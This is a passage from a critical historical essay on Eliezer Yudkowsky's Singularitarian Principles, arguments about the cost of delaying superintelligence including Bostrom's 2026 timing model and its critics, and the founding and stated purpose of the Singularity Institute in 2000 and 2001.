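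The definition contains no such duty. It covers anyone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Yudkowsky included people who help out of curiosity, people who see the Singularity as a means to something else, and people who merely think it better than the alternatives. Religious motives were acceptable if kept out of the engineering. "It's not that we demand altruism," he wrote. He avoided criticizing selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies rest on it, which he attributed to an overreaction against Communism. A person who finds the Singularity desirable but does nothing about it has not broken a rule and is simply not a Singularitarian.

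The moral urgency comes from two of the descriptive principles, Apotheosis and Solidarity. Under Apotheosis, Yudkowsky wrote that he could look any suffering person in the eye because he was working to end all suffering permanently. Under Solidarity, he repeated his argument that superintelligence had to come before a superweapon, which he saw as very close to a duty. But he classed both as principles that a Singularitarian could reject, and his own "ultimate reason" for being one was neither compassion nor survival.

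### The argument from past error

Yudkowsky gave that reason under Intelligence, starting from Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction. A dog could not have understood an ape, a hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the 1800s. He then applied this idea to philosophy, arguing that anyone who debates what humanity should do relies on considerations that a Neanderthal could never have understood and most people in history never encountered. If the right answer depends on those considerations, nearly everyone in the past would have got it wrong.

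He included himself in this, writing that without what he had learned in the previous five years, "I would get everything wrong". He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be discovered as he had already found. He concluded that if humanity is too young to understand the grounds on which it should choose, all it has left is "the appreciation of intelligence", and the best it can do is create minds that will understand.

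This improves on his 1998 argument, in which he had simply told Bostrom that neither of them knew the objective morality. Now he had the long record of people being wrong as evidence. He also thought the principle, which he called the "sovereignty of intelligence", was hard to attack without conceding it. A critic with a clever new argument against it would have to admit that people who lived before the argument existed would have reached the wrong conclusion. The critic would then be conceding that being right depends on what somebody is able to think of.

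Much of the evidence, however, involves no increase in intelligence in Yudkowsky's own sense. Under Ultratechnology, he had insisted that greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware and not just a new philosophy. Socrates had the same kind of brain as the people of the 1800s, but they could draw on two thousand years of other people's discoveries and arguments. Yudkowsky's own five years of progress came from reading and thinking with the same brain. These cases suggest that ordinary humans who go on arguing for a few more centuries will understand a great deal more than we do, which is at least as good a reason for patience as for building an AI. The dog and the ape did have different brains from ours, but they held no mistaken philosophical views for a better brain to correct.

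If the best thinkers of every age have been wrong about the deepest questions, belief in the sovereignty of intelligence may be mistaken too. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this when he wrote that there must be at least one equally deep argument that he did not know. He did not consider how such an argument might affect his plans. He proposed to create a superintelligence based on the arguments available in 2000, even though people might not be able to undo it.

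He thought that, on the human scale, respect for intelligence would protect the movement from "the banality of fanaticism". He conceded that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour and not excuse cloudy thinking just because it served the cause.

### Independence and Nonsuppression

Independence means that a Singularitarian does not need other Singularitarians. If all but one of them died in a trucking accident, the survivor would carry on. Yudkowsky derived this partly from the Extropians' dislike of authority and partly from his view that organisations existed only as "a common delusion distributed across a thousand minds". People with the same goal would cooperate because they were useful to one another, and would not need leaders, followers or gratitude. He warned that this principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the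 others did. It was also among the oldest, since in the mailing list's charter of April 1999 he had already denied having authority over other Singularitarians. When someone proposed the name "Eliezerarians" in September 2000, he cited Independence in reply.

The principle of Nonsuppression was meant to stop people with different plans from fighting when nobody was in charge. The institute would eventually reverse it. It applied in particular to nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before the nanowar he expected, and delaying nanotechnology was the obvious way to gain time, but he refused to try.

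The principle of Nonsuppression dates from 1 September 1999. A list member, Edwin Evans, had asked whether Yudkowsky would object if governments banned assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, answered by quoting a Transtopian web page that called AI one of the biggest liabilities and called for research on it to be "curbed if necessary". He guessed that den Otter had written the page, and den Otter confirmed this the same day. Yudkowsky said that if the Transtopians succeeded, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology in return. He was "still running the numbers", but thought that perhaps Nonsuppression ought to be one of the Singularitarian Principles.

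Four months later he had four reasons for it. The pragmatic one was that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He compared it to refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which could have let Hitler win. Vinge had made a similar case against bans in 1993. Evans, however, had already suggested that making nanotechnology illegal could be quite effective, especially if several countries did so early, because it would take a lot of money and organisation to develop. Yudkowsky replied that Iraq might get nanotechnology instead of the United States, and that an outlawed AI project would have to run in secret, with no public supervision to catch its errors. The point about secrecy is a good one, but the point about Iraq assumes that Iraq could have developed nanotechnology, which Evans doubted. The wartime example shows the danger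 of abstaining alone while an enemy goes ahead, but it does not address an agreement that binds both sides.

Den Otter objected that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that nobody should try to prevent a technology from being created, but somebody should try to prevent it from spreading. Once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had succeeded, he said he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" to stop anyone else from getting the technology. When a member whose employer designed computer chips complained about control freaks, Yudkowsky answered that this was "pretty much the idea", although he really wanted AI, which would make global surveillance unnecessary. The Principles include his distinction between creating and spreading a technology, but not his support for Zyvex conquering the world.

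His next reason was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each of two sides does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky supposed that for every transhumanist who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably one who feels the reverse. Each would like to see the other's field banned. If both try to get their way, they spend their energy sabotaging each other and leave the future to people with less foresight.

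This works only if both sides would rather see both technologies go ahead than see both held back. Yudkowsky asked his readers to take "hate" as "believes will destroy the world". Someone who believes that about AI and also thinks a ban would hold should prefer to have both held back, and so has no reason to accept the truce. The dilemma therefore depends on the pragmatic claim that bans do not work. Yudkowsky himself could accept the truce because he still hoped that AI would win the race.

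The political reason was that fear of one technology spreads to others. Yudkowsky compared asking for regulation to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. A campaigner who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that also covered AI, because any politician who looked into one field would discover the others. This forecast is plausible, but it is a reason to avoid regulation only for people who want at least one of those technologies left alone. Den Otter wanted uploading, but he did not mind the prospect of broad regulation because he thought laws could be broken or evaded. Yudkowsky asked him why he expected nanotechnology laws to be easier to evade than AI laws.

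Ethics came last, and Yudkowsky traced it to uncertainty. He wrote that the end does not justify the means because, in human life, the end so often fails to arrive or turns out to be worthless. He could not presume to know better than the transhumanists who were developing "dangerous" technologies, and for all he knew, AI hardware would need nanotechnology research. Suppressing technologies was like "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". This modesty is attractive, but he applied it only to stopping technologies. A person who cannot trust his own judgement about which technologies to prevent has the same reason to distrust his decision to build a superintelligence, where a mistake could affect everyone.

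The principle of nonsuppression prohibited Singularitarians from starting suppression but allowed them to retaliate. Yudkowsky defined suppression as coercion, or as an attempt to crush competitors instead of converting them. Any project that deliberately moved against a Singularitarian's own technology was "fair game". Worley asked for similar restraint from people outside the movement, urging readers who were frightened of the Singularity to work on safe versions of AI and nanotechnology instead of blocking its supporters' efforts.

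## Death, suffering and the cost of delay

Apotheosis and Solidarity, the two principles behind the creed's moral urgency, together make a case against delaying AI.

### Apotheosis and Solidarity

Under "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky contrasted the prospect of endless life and growth with the world as it was. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day and that most of the survivors lived "lives of quiet desperation". He meant to end suffering, including old age, poverty, illiteracy and torture, and said that working against it had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country.

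He did not promise success. He thought superintelligences might have no reason to like us and might break us up for spare atoms. He also thought they might be right to do so, in which case we would agree if we were intelligent enough to understand. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good", though he would choose Apotheosis if no such good existed. He therefore ranked even the end of death below whatever a superintelligence might find valuable, as he had in his earlier argument from moral ignorance.

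Under "Solidarity", Yudkowsky argued that no species can stay at the human level forever. He thought somebody would alter a brain or write an AI within a thousand years, whatever the safeguards, and that evolution alone would produce superintelligence within a million. He also argued that if a species could spread through space with minds like ours, one would already have filled the universe, including the Earth. The empty sky is poor evidence for his claim, because superintelligences could have filled the universe too, and he admitted that he could think of no outcome that fitted what we see. The argument also gives no reason to hurry, since it is about what would happen over a thousand years or more.

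Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because of the dangers in the meantime, above all nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnology. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and people could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because "intelligence can have conscience". But people have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying themselves, so a superweapon would not necessarily destroy humanity. A superintelligence could also lack a conscience, in which case it may be more dangerous than a superweapon.

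Yudkowsky also saw no point in waiting. He wrote that delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species" and that it would leave many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until the Apotheosis. A long delay would also require coercion, which he expected to backfire by driving the work into secrecy, as he thought a ban on nanotechnology would.

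Most of this argument depends on the claim about fundamental options. If waiting cannot improve the odds, 150,000 people die during each day of delay for no benefit. But Bostrom had already suggested a way to improve the odds in 1998, which was to give the superintelligence a strong desire to protect people. Work of that kind takes time, which a delay would provide.

In Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that even if we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it less pointless to die in the creation of something better than to die of old age or in a nanowar. He conceded that it was much less attractive than Apotheosis, and said that the best available action is not always a good one.

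The 150,000 daily deaths cannot support this passage, because a Shiva-Singularity would kill everybody. The passage makes sense only if the successor has great value of its own. The comparison with old age is also misleading, because extinction leaves no one behind, unlike most deaths from old age. The comparison with nanowar is fairer, but only for someone who thinks the war is nearly certain.

### The price of a year

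Yudkowsky gave the number of deaths without weighing it against the risk of extinction. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die in a year, which was 0.9% of the 6.1 billion alive in 2000. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability *p*, and that launching it a year later would do so with a smaller probability *q*. If *N* people are alive now, an immediate launch kills *pN* of them on average. If we wait, *d* people die during the year, and the launch then kills *q*(*N* − *d*) on average. Waiting saves lives if

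*p* − *q* > (*d*/*N*)(1 − *q*).

When the risk of extinction is small, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. When the risk is large, a smaller cut is enough, because many of the people who die during the year would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is still 50% after the delay, a cut of 0.45 points is enough. If it is still 90%, the top of the range Yudkowsky mentioned in 1998, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough.

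This calculation counts only people who are alive now and treats every death equally. That fits the creed, because an eighty-year-old who dies a year too early loses the same endless life as a child does. The calculation also assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us will eventually end death. Even if it took ten years to cure old age, a year's delay in building it would postpone the cure by a year and lead to roughly the same number of extra deaths. The calculation leaves out pain and poverty, which would add to the harm of waiting. Finally, it assumes that nothing else is likely to destroy humanity during that year.

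Yudkowsky would have rejected the last assumption. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the EA Forum, sums up his 1999 forecasts as at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. Spread evenly over the sixteen years to 2015, that comes to about 7% a year, eight times the share of people who die annually from all causes. On his own figures, the daily deaths were a small part of the harm from delay. In 1999 he had not counted them at all, because he thought the date of the Singularity did not matter morally, though he had changed his mind by the time he wrote about his grandparents.

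Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), using the United Nations' 2024 projections, gives 63.1 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. Its *World population* gives a population of 8.23 billion for that year. More people die each day than in 2000, but they are a smaller share of the population, so the break-even cut in extinction risk falls to about 0.77 percentage points. At low levels of risk, one percentage point is now worth about sixteen months of delay, compared with thirteen in 2000.

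### Counting future generations

The main reply to this argument for speed is to count the people who have not been born yet. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with a loss far larger than 150,000 deaths a day. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains ten trillion stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

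Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, that reducing such risks should be their "priority number one, two, three and four".

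This answers the argument from daily deaths but not the argument about superweapons. If waiting made extinction more likely, we should hurry under Bostrom's rule. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching an AI with the risk of some other catastrophe during the wait. In this model, people should stop waiting once the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of a safe launch no longer exceeds the yearly risk of the other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". So people who care about the distant future can still disagree about speed, but only if they disagree about the size of the risks.

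The 2003 argument also depends on the premise that it is a loss if possible people never come to exist. Many philosophers deny this. On a person-affecting view, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, but no reason to create more people for their own sake. Bostrom devoted the last part of the essay to this view. If nobody now alive could expect to live much longer than usual, each of six billion people would lose about forty years of life in an extinction. He thought that preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outweigh every other cause.

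If some living people might survive to enjoy the resources of the galaxies, they have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying before the technology arrives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of such survival below 1%. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them all. The essay accepted much of the reasoning behind Solidarity, at least for people who hold the person-affecting view.

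### Bostrom's model of 2026

Bostrom worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which was circulating by February of that year. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and cited 170,000 deaths a day. He was arguing against Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a global ban. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he replied. In 1998, Bostrom had wanted to wait, while Yudkowsky had not.

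His first model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumed that people now alive have forty years left on average, and that a friendly superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, giving them an expected 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years to life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

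Few people who want to slow AI down want it to stop for ever, so Bostrom's second model, which is about timing, is more useful. In it, people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year until the launch, and at 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, so that at 10% a year a risk of 20% falls to 18% after the first year. The best moment to launch comes when the yearly cut in risk no longer exceeds the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of a successful launch, apart from a small correction for deaths afterwards. This is the same rule as the break-even calculation above, with a higher death rate. Some of his results, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, are:

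| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |
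| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 2 years |

The waits are shortest when safety work achieves almost nothing, because there is usually little point in waiting for it, or when it works very fast, because it is soon finished.

The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths, with about 206 million in the first year, more than three times the actual number. With the actual rate of 0.77% in Bostrom's formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but the true answer is much closer to a decade than to eight months. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

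The best launch date also depends on Bostrom's other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would favour a later one. Bostrom calculated that if people could expect death rates to fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting fifty years than they now lose by waiting ten.

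In a more elaborate version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then slows down again. The best policy is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full use. Bostrom summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly run pause could do harm, and some of his reasons recall Solidarity. Work might go underground or move to less scrupulous developers, and enforcing the pause might require a powerful apparatus of control. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2000, he accepted that the right kind of pause could save lives, but he said his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

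### The critics

Most of the criticism was about what the model leaves out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic, apparently the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was examining the person-affecting view as part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories are each given some weight, and was not defending it as the correct one.

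Kulveit also expected people to quote the conclusion without its assumptions. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", which does not mention that the argument sets future generations aside. Bostrom writes in the PDF that it "becomes clear" that an early superintelligence would lengthen our lives, but in the online version he writes that it "becomes plausible".

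Another commenter applied the reasoning to earlier generations. They also faced certain death, so by this argument they should have risked everything for any slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but the objection needs only the weaker claim that most people would mind if humanity ended, even if everyone alive had a happy life first, and the model gives that preference no weight.

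The basic model also treats two different prospects as equal. In a footnote, Bostrom allowed the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, just like one with a 96% chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept the first launch, even though some of humanity would survive it. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One commenter thought that a near miss was more likely to leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. A serious chance of that would considerably lower the acceptable risk.

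The mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he found the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, though the 2003 essay had already discussed their interests. He made a better point about consent, which is that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström thought a solid majority should agree before anyone builds it. He doubted the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. The same objection applies to the Shiva-Singularity, which Yudkowsky had imagined as a goal for all of humanity without asking how humanity would agree to it.

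In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between gambling now and never having the benefits a false dichotomy, and argue for taking the time to do the job properly. This answers Bostrom's first model well, but his second already allows for waiting, so the dispute there is about the inputs. If the initial risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, even in his basic model it is best to wait more than 35 years, and if the risk does not fall at all, it is best never to launch. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky now is could therefore accept Bostrom's arithmetic, count only the people alive today, and still support a halt lasting decades.

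## How the creed shaped the institute's charter, 2000 to 2001

Since 1996 Yudkowsky had wanted people to build a superintelligence quickly, but he seems to have looked into founding an organisation to do it only in 1999. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, sent to the Extropians' list on 1 September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how two nonprofits had started: the Extropians' own Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a Californian body concerned mainly with nanotechnology. He asked who founded them, where the first money came from, what the volunteers did and what the charters said. He was sure that members could guess why he was asking, but told them not to take it as a promise.

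Work on the proposal was already under way. According to Timelines' heavily footnoted *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, subscribers to the Singularitarians' mailing list heard about the Plan, then titled "Creating the Singularity", on 17 September 1999. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have got much of an answer to his questions. In *The Plan to Singularity*, four months later, he complained that histories of nonprofits were "amazingly difficult to find" on the internet. He had to judge the cost of an institute from Foresight's spending of $404,000 in 1997 and the eleven staff it listed in 1999.

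### The institute in the Plan

Yudkowsky thought that any single project would use up its money writing and testing basic tools. He therefore proposed in the Plan to give away the core of the AI. Programmers around the world would improve its source code without pay, as they had improved the Linux operating system. The first versions would find bugs and make software cheaper to write, rather than try to replace human experts, which AI companies had often promised and failed to do. Businesses would therefore have a reason to adopt these versions. An industry would grow up around the free code, and its improvements to the code would bring a seed AI closer.

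He wanted an industry because he doubted that a private group could move fast enough. He expected nanotechnology by about 2010, but AI only by 2020 if nobody intervened. He therefore aimed to finish the seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

The institute would pay for what volunteers and companies were unlikely to do. It would fund the first prototype, look after the legal side of the open-source work and, at the end, finance the seed AI and rent a supercomputer to run it. It would also give supporters somewhere to send money. Yudkowsky expected it to grow in stages as donations allowed:

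| Stage | Money needed | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to obtain charity status, so that the institute could accept gifts and apply for grants |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | Two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and conventions |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, perhaps in time to beat nanotechnology |

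He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time, so most of the money in the last row was meant to reach it sooner.

Yudkowsky considered starting a company instead but decided against it. He thought a company would take years to build and would most likely fail. He expected investors to insist on keeping the code private, which would mean giving up a thousand volunteers to gain about nine more paid developers. He also doubted that any investor would accept the real aim, which was "to bring about the end of the human condition", with profit as a pleasant side effect.

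A charity has to have a board of directors, however. In what Yudkowsky called his nightmare, the seed AI is almost ready to run, and the board consists of donors who liked the sound of the Singularity but never took it seriously. They lose their nerve, or they demand that the engineers build in something like Asimov's Laws. His answer to who should decide how to program the AI was "Well, me, of course", and then, more impartially, whoever knew the most about it. He did not want the board, a vote of Singularitarians, or a vote of the whole planet to decide, because he considered it an engineering question.

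Yudkowsky's safeguard was openness: the institute would publish its code, accounts and salaries, and the staff's contracts would let them all leave together. If the directors interfered, the engineers could threaten to take the code and start another institute. This applied the principle of Independence to an organisation, and it would have protected the engineers without protecting anyone else from them. What a superintelligence should want is only partly an engineering question, and knowing how a system works does not qualify a person to choose its goals for everybody. Yudkowsky conceded that the engineers might make mistakes, but he thought that making the question political would be worse, and he didn't consider that a board might be right to lose its nerve.

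He was just as wary of governments. He wanted supporters to be ready to fight any regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries, so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and to remember that it might have to go underground. He also believed that a charity would lose its charitable status if it lobbied politicians, and expected to need a separate committee for lobbying. US law allows public charities to do a limited amount of it.

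### Incorporation and tax exemption

Yudkowsky did not want to be the founder. He wrote in the Plan that he had the wrong personality for it, and he asked for someone with drive and charisma to run the institute while he worked on the AI. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur whom he knew from the Extropians' list, took on at least part of that role. By September 2000 Atkins was signing messages as the institute's Director and Yudkowsky as Research Fellow.

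Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. Some accounts give 22 July, including *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, which lists only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. The evidence for the 27th is better. A passage from the institute's own website, quoted in Timelines, expressly gives it as the date of incorporation, lists all three founders, and identifies the Georgia Nonprofit Corporation Code as the governing law. The institute also credited all three in a later account of its history. The first tax return confirms the month but not the day. The 22nd may be the day the founders decided to go ahead, or it may be a mistake.

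The institute's website was running by 14 September 2000, the date of its earliest archived copy. The articles of incorporation and bylaws were online in 2005, when the Wikipedia article linked to them, but neither seems to be available there now. The tax return and the founders' public statements are therefore the best evidence of what the institute was for.

On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a "501(c)(3) public charity". Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts an organisation from income tax, and lets its donors deduct their gifts, if the organisation serves a charitable, educational, scientific or similar purpose and not anyone's private gain. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had classed the Extropy and Foresight institutes as educational charities and his own as a scientific one, because it would do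 the research itself. He had also thought that grants from private foundations might be the best source of money at first, but the institute's website described individual donors as its only source of funds.

### The stated purpose

The institute's earliest clear statement of purpose came within six weeks of its incorporation. Natasha Vita-More, a member of the Extropians' list, asked whether the institute meant to research the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that the founders had analyzed the question far enough to know that this course was much more promising than any other. This was a bold claim, given that he marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete in the same few days. Atkins passed the reply on and explained that another group, run by John Smart, was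 handling "other stuff" such as conferences, research and spreading the idea.

The institute formally stated its purpose on its tax returns, where a US charity must declare each year the purpose that justifies its exemption. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists these returns back to 2000. Timelines quotes the first as giving the purpose "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording the institute kept until 2006. By contrast, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, gives the mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", which does not commit MIRI to creating anything.

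The institute could not complete its first return, for 2000, until the year was over, and probably did so in early 2001, so the wording may be somewhat later than the institute's founding. Yudkowsky was then writing a long document on Friendly AI, and he released a draft on 18 April. The return is good evidence that the founders were committed to a Friendly AI by the spring of 2001, but weaker evidence that they described their goal that way in July 2000. The word "Friendly" does not appear in Yudkowsky's reply to Vita-More.

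A third statement, from April 2001, is the most explicit. It is Yudkowsky's longer announcement of the tax exemption, published by the Foresight Institute (2001). He wrote that the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". He said its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI more intelligent than humans.

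All three statements make building AI the central task. In keeping with the creed's principle of Activism, the founders set up an organisation to bring about the Singularity, not to study it. The tax return doesn't mention the Singularity, but the creed's chosen route to it was an AI that improves itself.

The principle of Globalism is harder to trace. A public charity suited it, but the law requires every such charity to serve the public, so the institute's legal form shows little about its founders' beliefs. "Friendly" is the only word in the exempt purpose that concerns anyone's benefit.

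The word "Friendly" marked a change in the creed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he was drafting that spring, Yudkowsky set out the design features an AI would need in order to be Friendly. This implied that intelligence alone would not make an AI benevolent, and that builders who hurried might leave those features out. Only fifteen months earlier, in the Plan, he had written that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity it got, since the alternative was destruction by nanotechnology. He had defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with the power to prevent a catastrophe, and had expected the seed AI to decide for itself what to do next. But an institute whose purpose was to create a Friendly AI had to care which kind of Singularity it brought about. Building a superintelligence indifferent to people would have failed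 that exempt purpose, even though it met the Plan's definition of success.

The founders also kept the creed separate from the charity, in line with Independence. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had argued against paid membership, and perhaps against having members at all. The Singularitarians' mailing list moved to the institute's website, but readers were to regard it as controlled by "the individual Eliezer Yudkowsky", according to a notice quoted in Timelines. Donors did not have to accept the Principles.

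### What the founders dropped

Yudkowsky had set aside the plan for an open-source AI and an industry around it within weeks of the incorporation, if not before. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that the institute did not currently intend to develop its AI by an open-source method, and that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary. He had reduced the Plan's fourteen technological steps to three stages of a seed AI, which "a private research team" would design. He kept the old strategy in reserve in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

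Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. When he released it on 18 May 2000, he announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In January he had written that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, but he now thought a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had supposed. The new strategy depended almost entirely on his theory, which nobody had yet turned into a working system.

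In April 2001 Adrian Tymes, a list member who had built complex systems, objected that Yudkowsky would have to publish notes detailed enough for somebody else to build the AI. Tymes thought that in practice it would not get built otherwise. He had a point, because other programmers find errors that a design's author has missed, and Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for open source in the Plan.

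Keeping the code private had another drawback, which Yudkowsky does not mention in his note. If the board interfered, the engineers could no longer take the code and leave without the institute's permission. The change had an advantage if AI was dangerous, because anyone could use a published seed AI, including people who did not care whether it was Friendly. But Yudkowsky justified the change by the resources it would save, not by safety.

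The institute kept one open-source project for a time. In July 2001 it began developing Flare, the programming language that Yudkowsky had sketched in the Plan as a first step. According to the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, the institute shelved Flare within a year, after deciding that inventing a language for AI "reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". It officially cancelled the project in 2003.

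### Whether the aim was to accelerate AI

Later writers often say the founders set up the institute to accelerate AI, which fairly describes what Yudkowsky proposed in January 2000. He wanted to create an entire industry to bring AI sooner, and he hoped companies with no interest in the Singularity would do much of the work.

That description fits the institute that Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporated less accurately. He had published the new theory ten weeks before the incorporation, so the founders may already have given up the idea of an industry by then. Once they meant to build the AI with a private team, they no longer needed other people's projects to go faster. By April 2001, they wanted those projects to adopt Friendly AI. The creed's old phrase "as fast as possible" does not appear in the institute's exempt purpose.

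The founders still wanted a superintelligence soon and intended to build it themselves. Yudkowsky had ended his reply to Vita-More with the remark that "time is valuable", and he kept both the case for speed and the target dates in the revised Principles and Plan of April 2001. But once incorporated, the institute did not set out to speed up AI research in general.

The institute did not begin as a safety organisation, although the Wikipedia article of 2005 says the founders set it up after long discussions of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky had known since 1998 that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but the danger he planned for in January 2000 was that nanotechnology would come first. The longest section in the table of contents he posted with the Plan is about what to do in that case, and none of the headings mentions the AI's goals.

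## Early supporters and the charge of religion, 1999 to 2001

According to Timelines, the institute began accepting donations only in April 2001, after it received its tax exemption. For the first eight months, the money presumably came from two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, since Brian was already supporting Yudkowsky. The couple had met on the Extropians' mailing list. The creed's other early supporters came mainly from the same list, two smaller lists devoted to the Singularity, and the Foresight Institute.

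### The mailing lists

The Singularitarians' own mailing list opened on 11 March 1999 for people working towards the Singularity. Another list, SL4, was for discussing it, and its first message went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that ranks people by how strange a future they can contemplate calmly. The Principles place Luddites at minus two on this scale. Members of SL4 discussed transhumanism, superintelligence and threats to human survival. Shortly before the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one.

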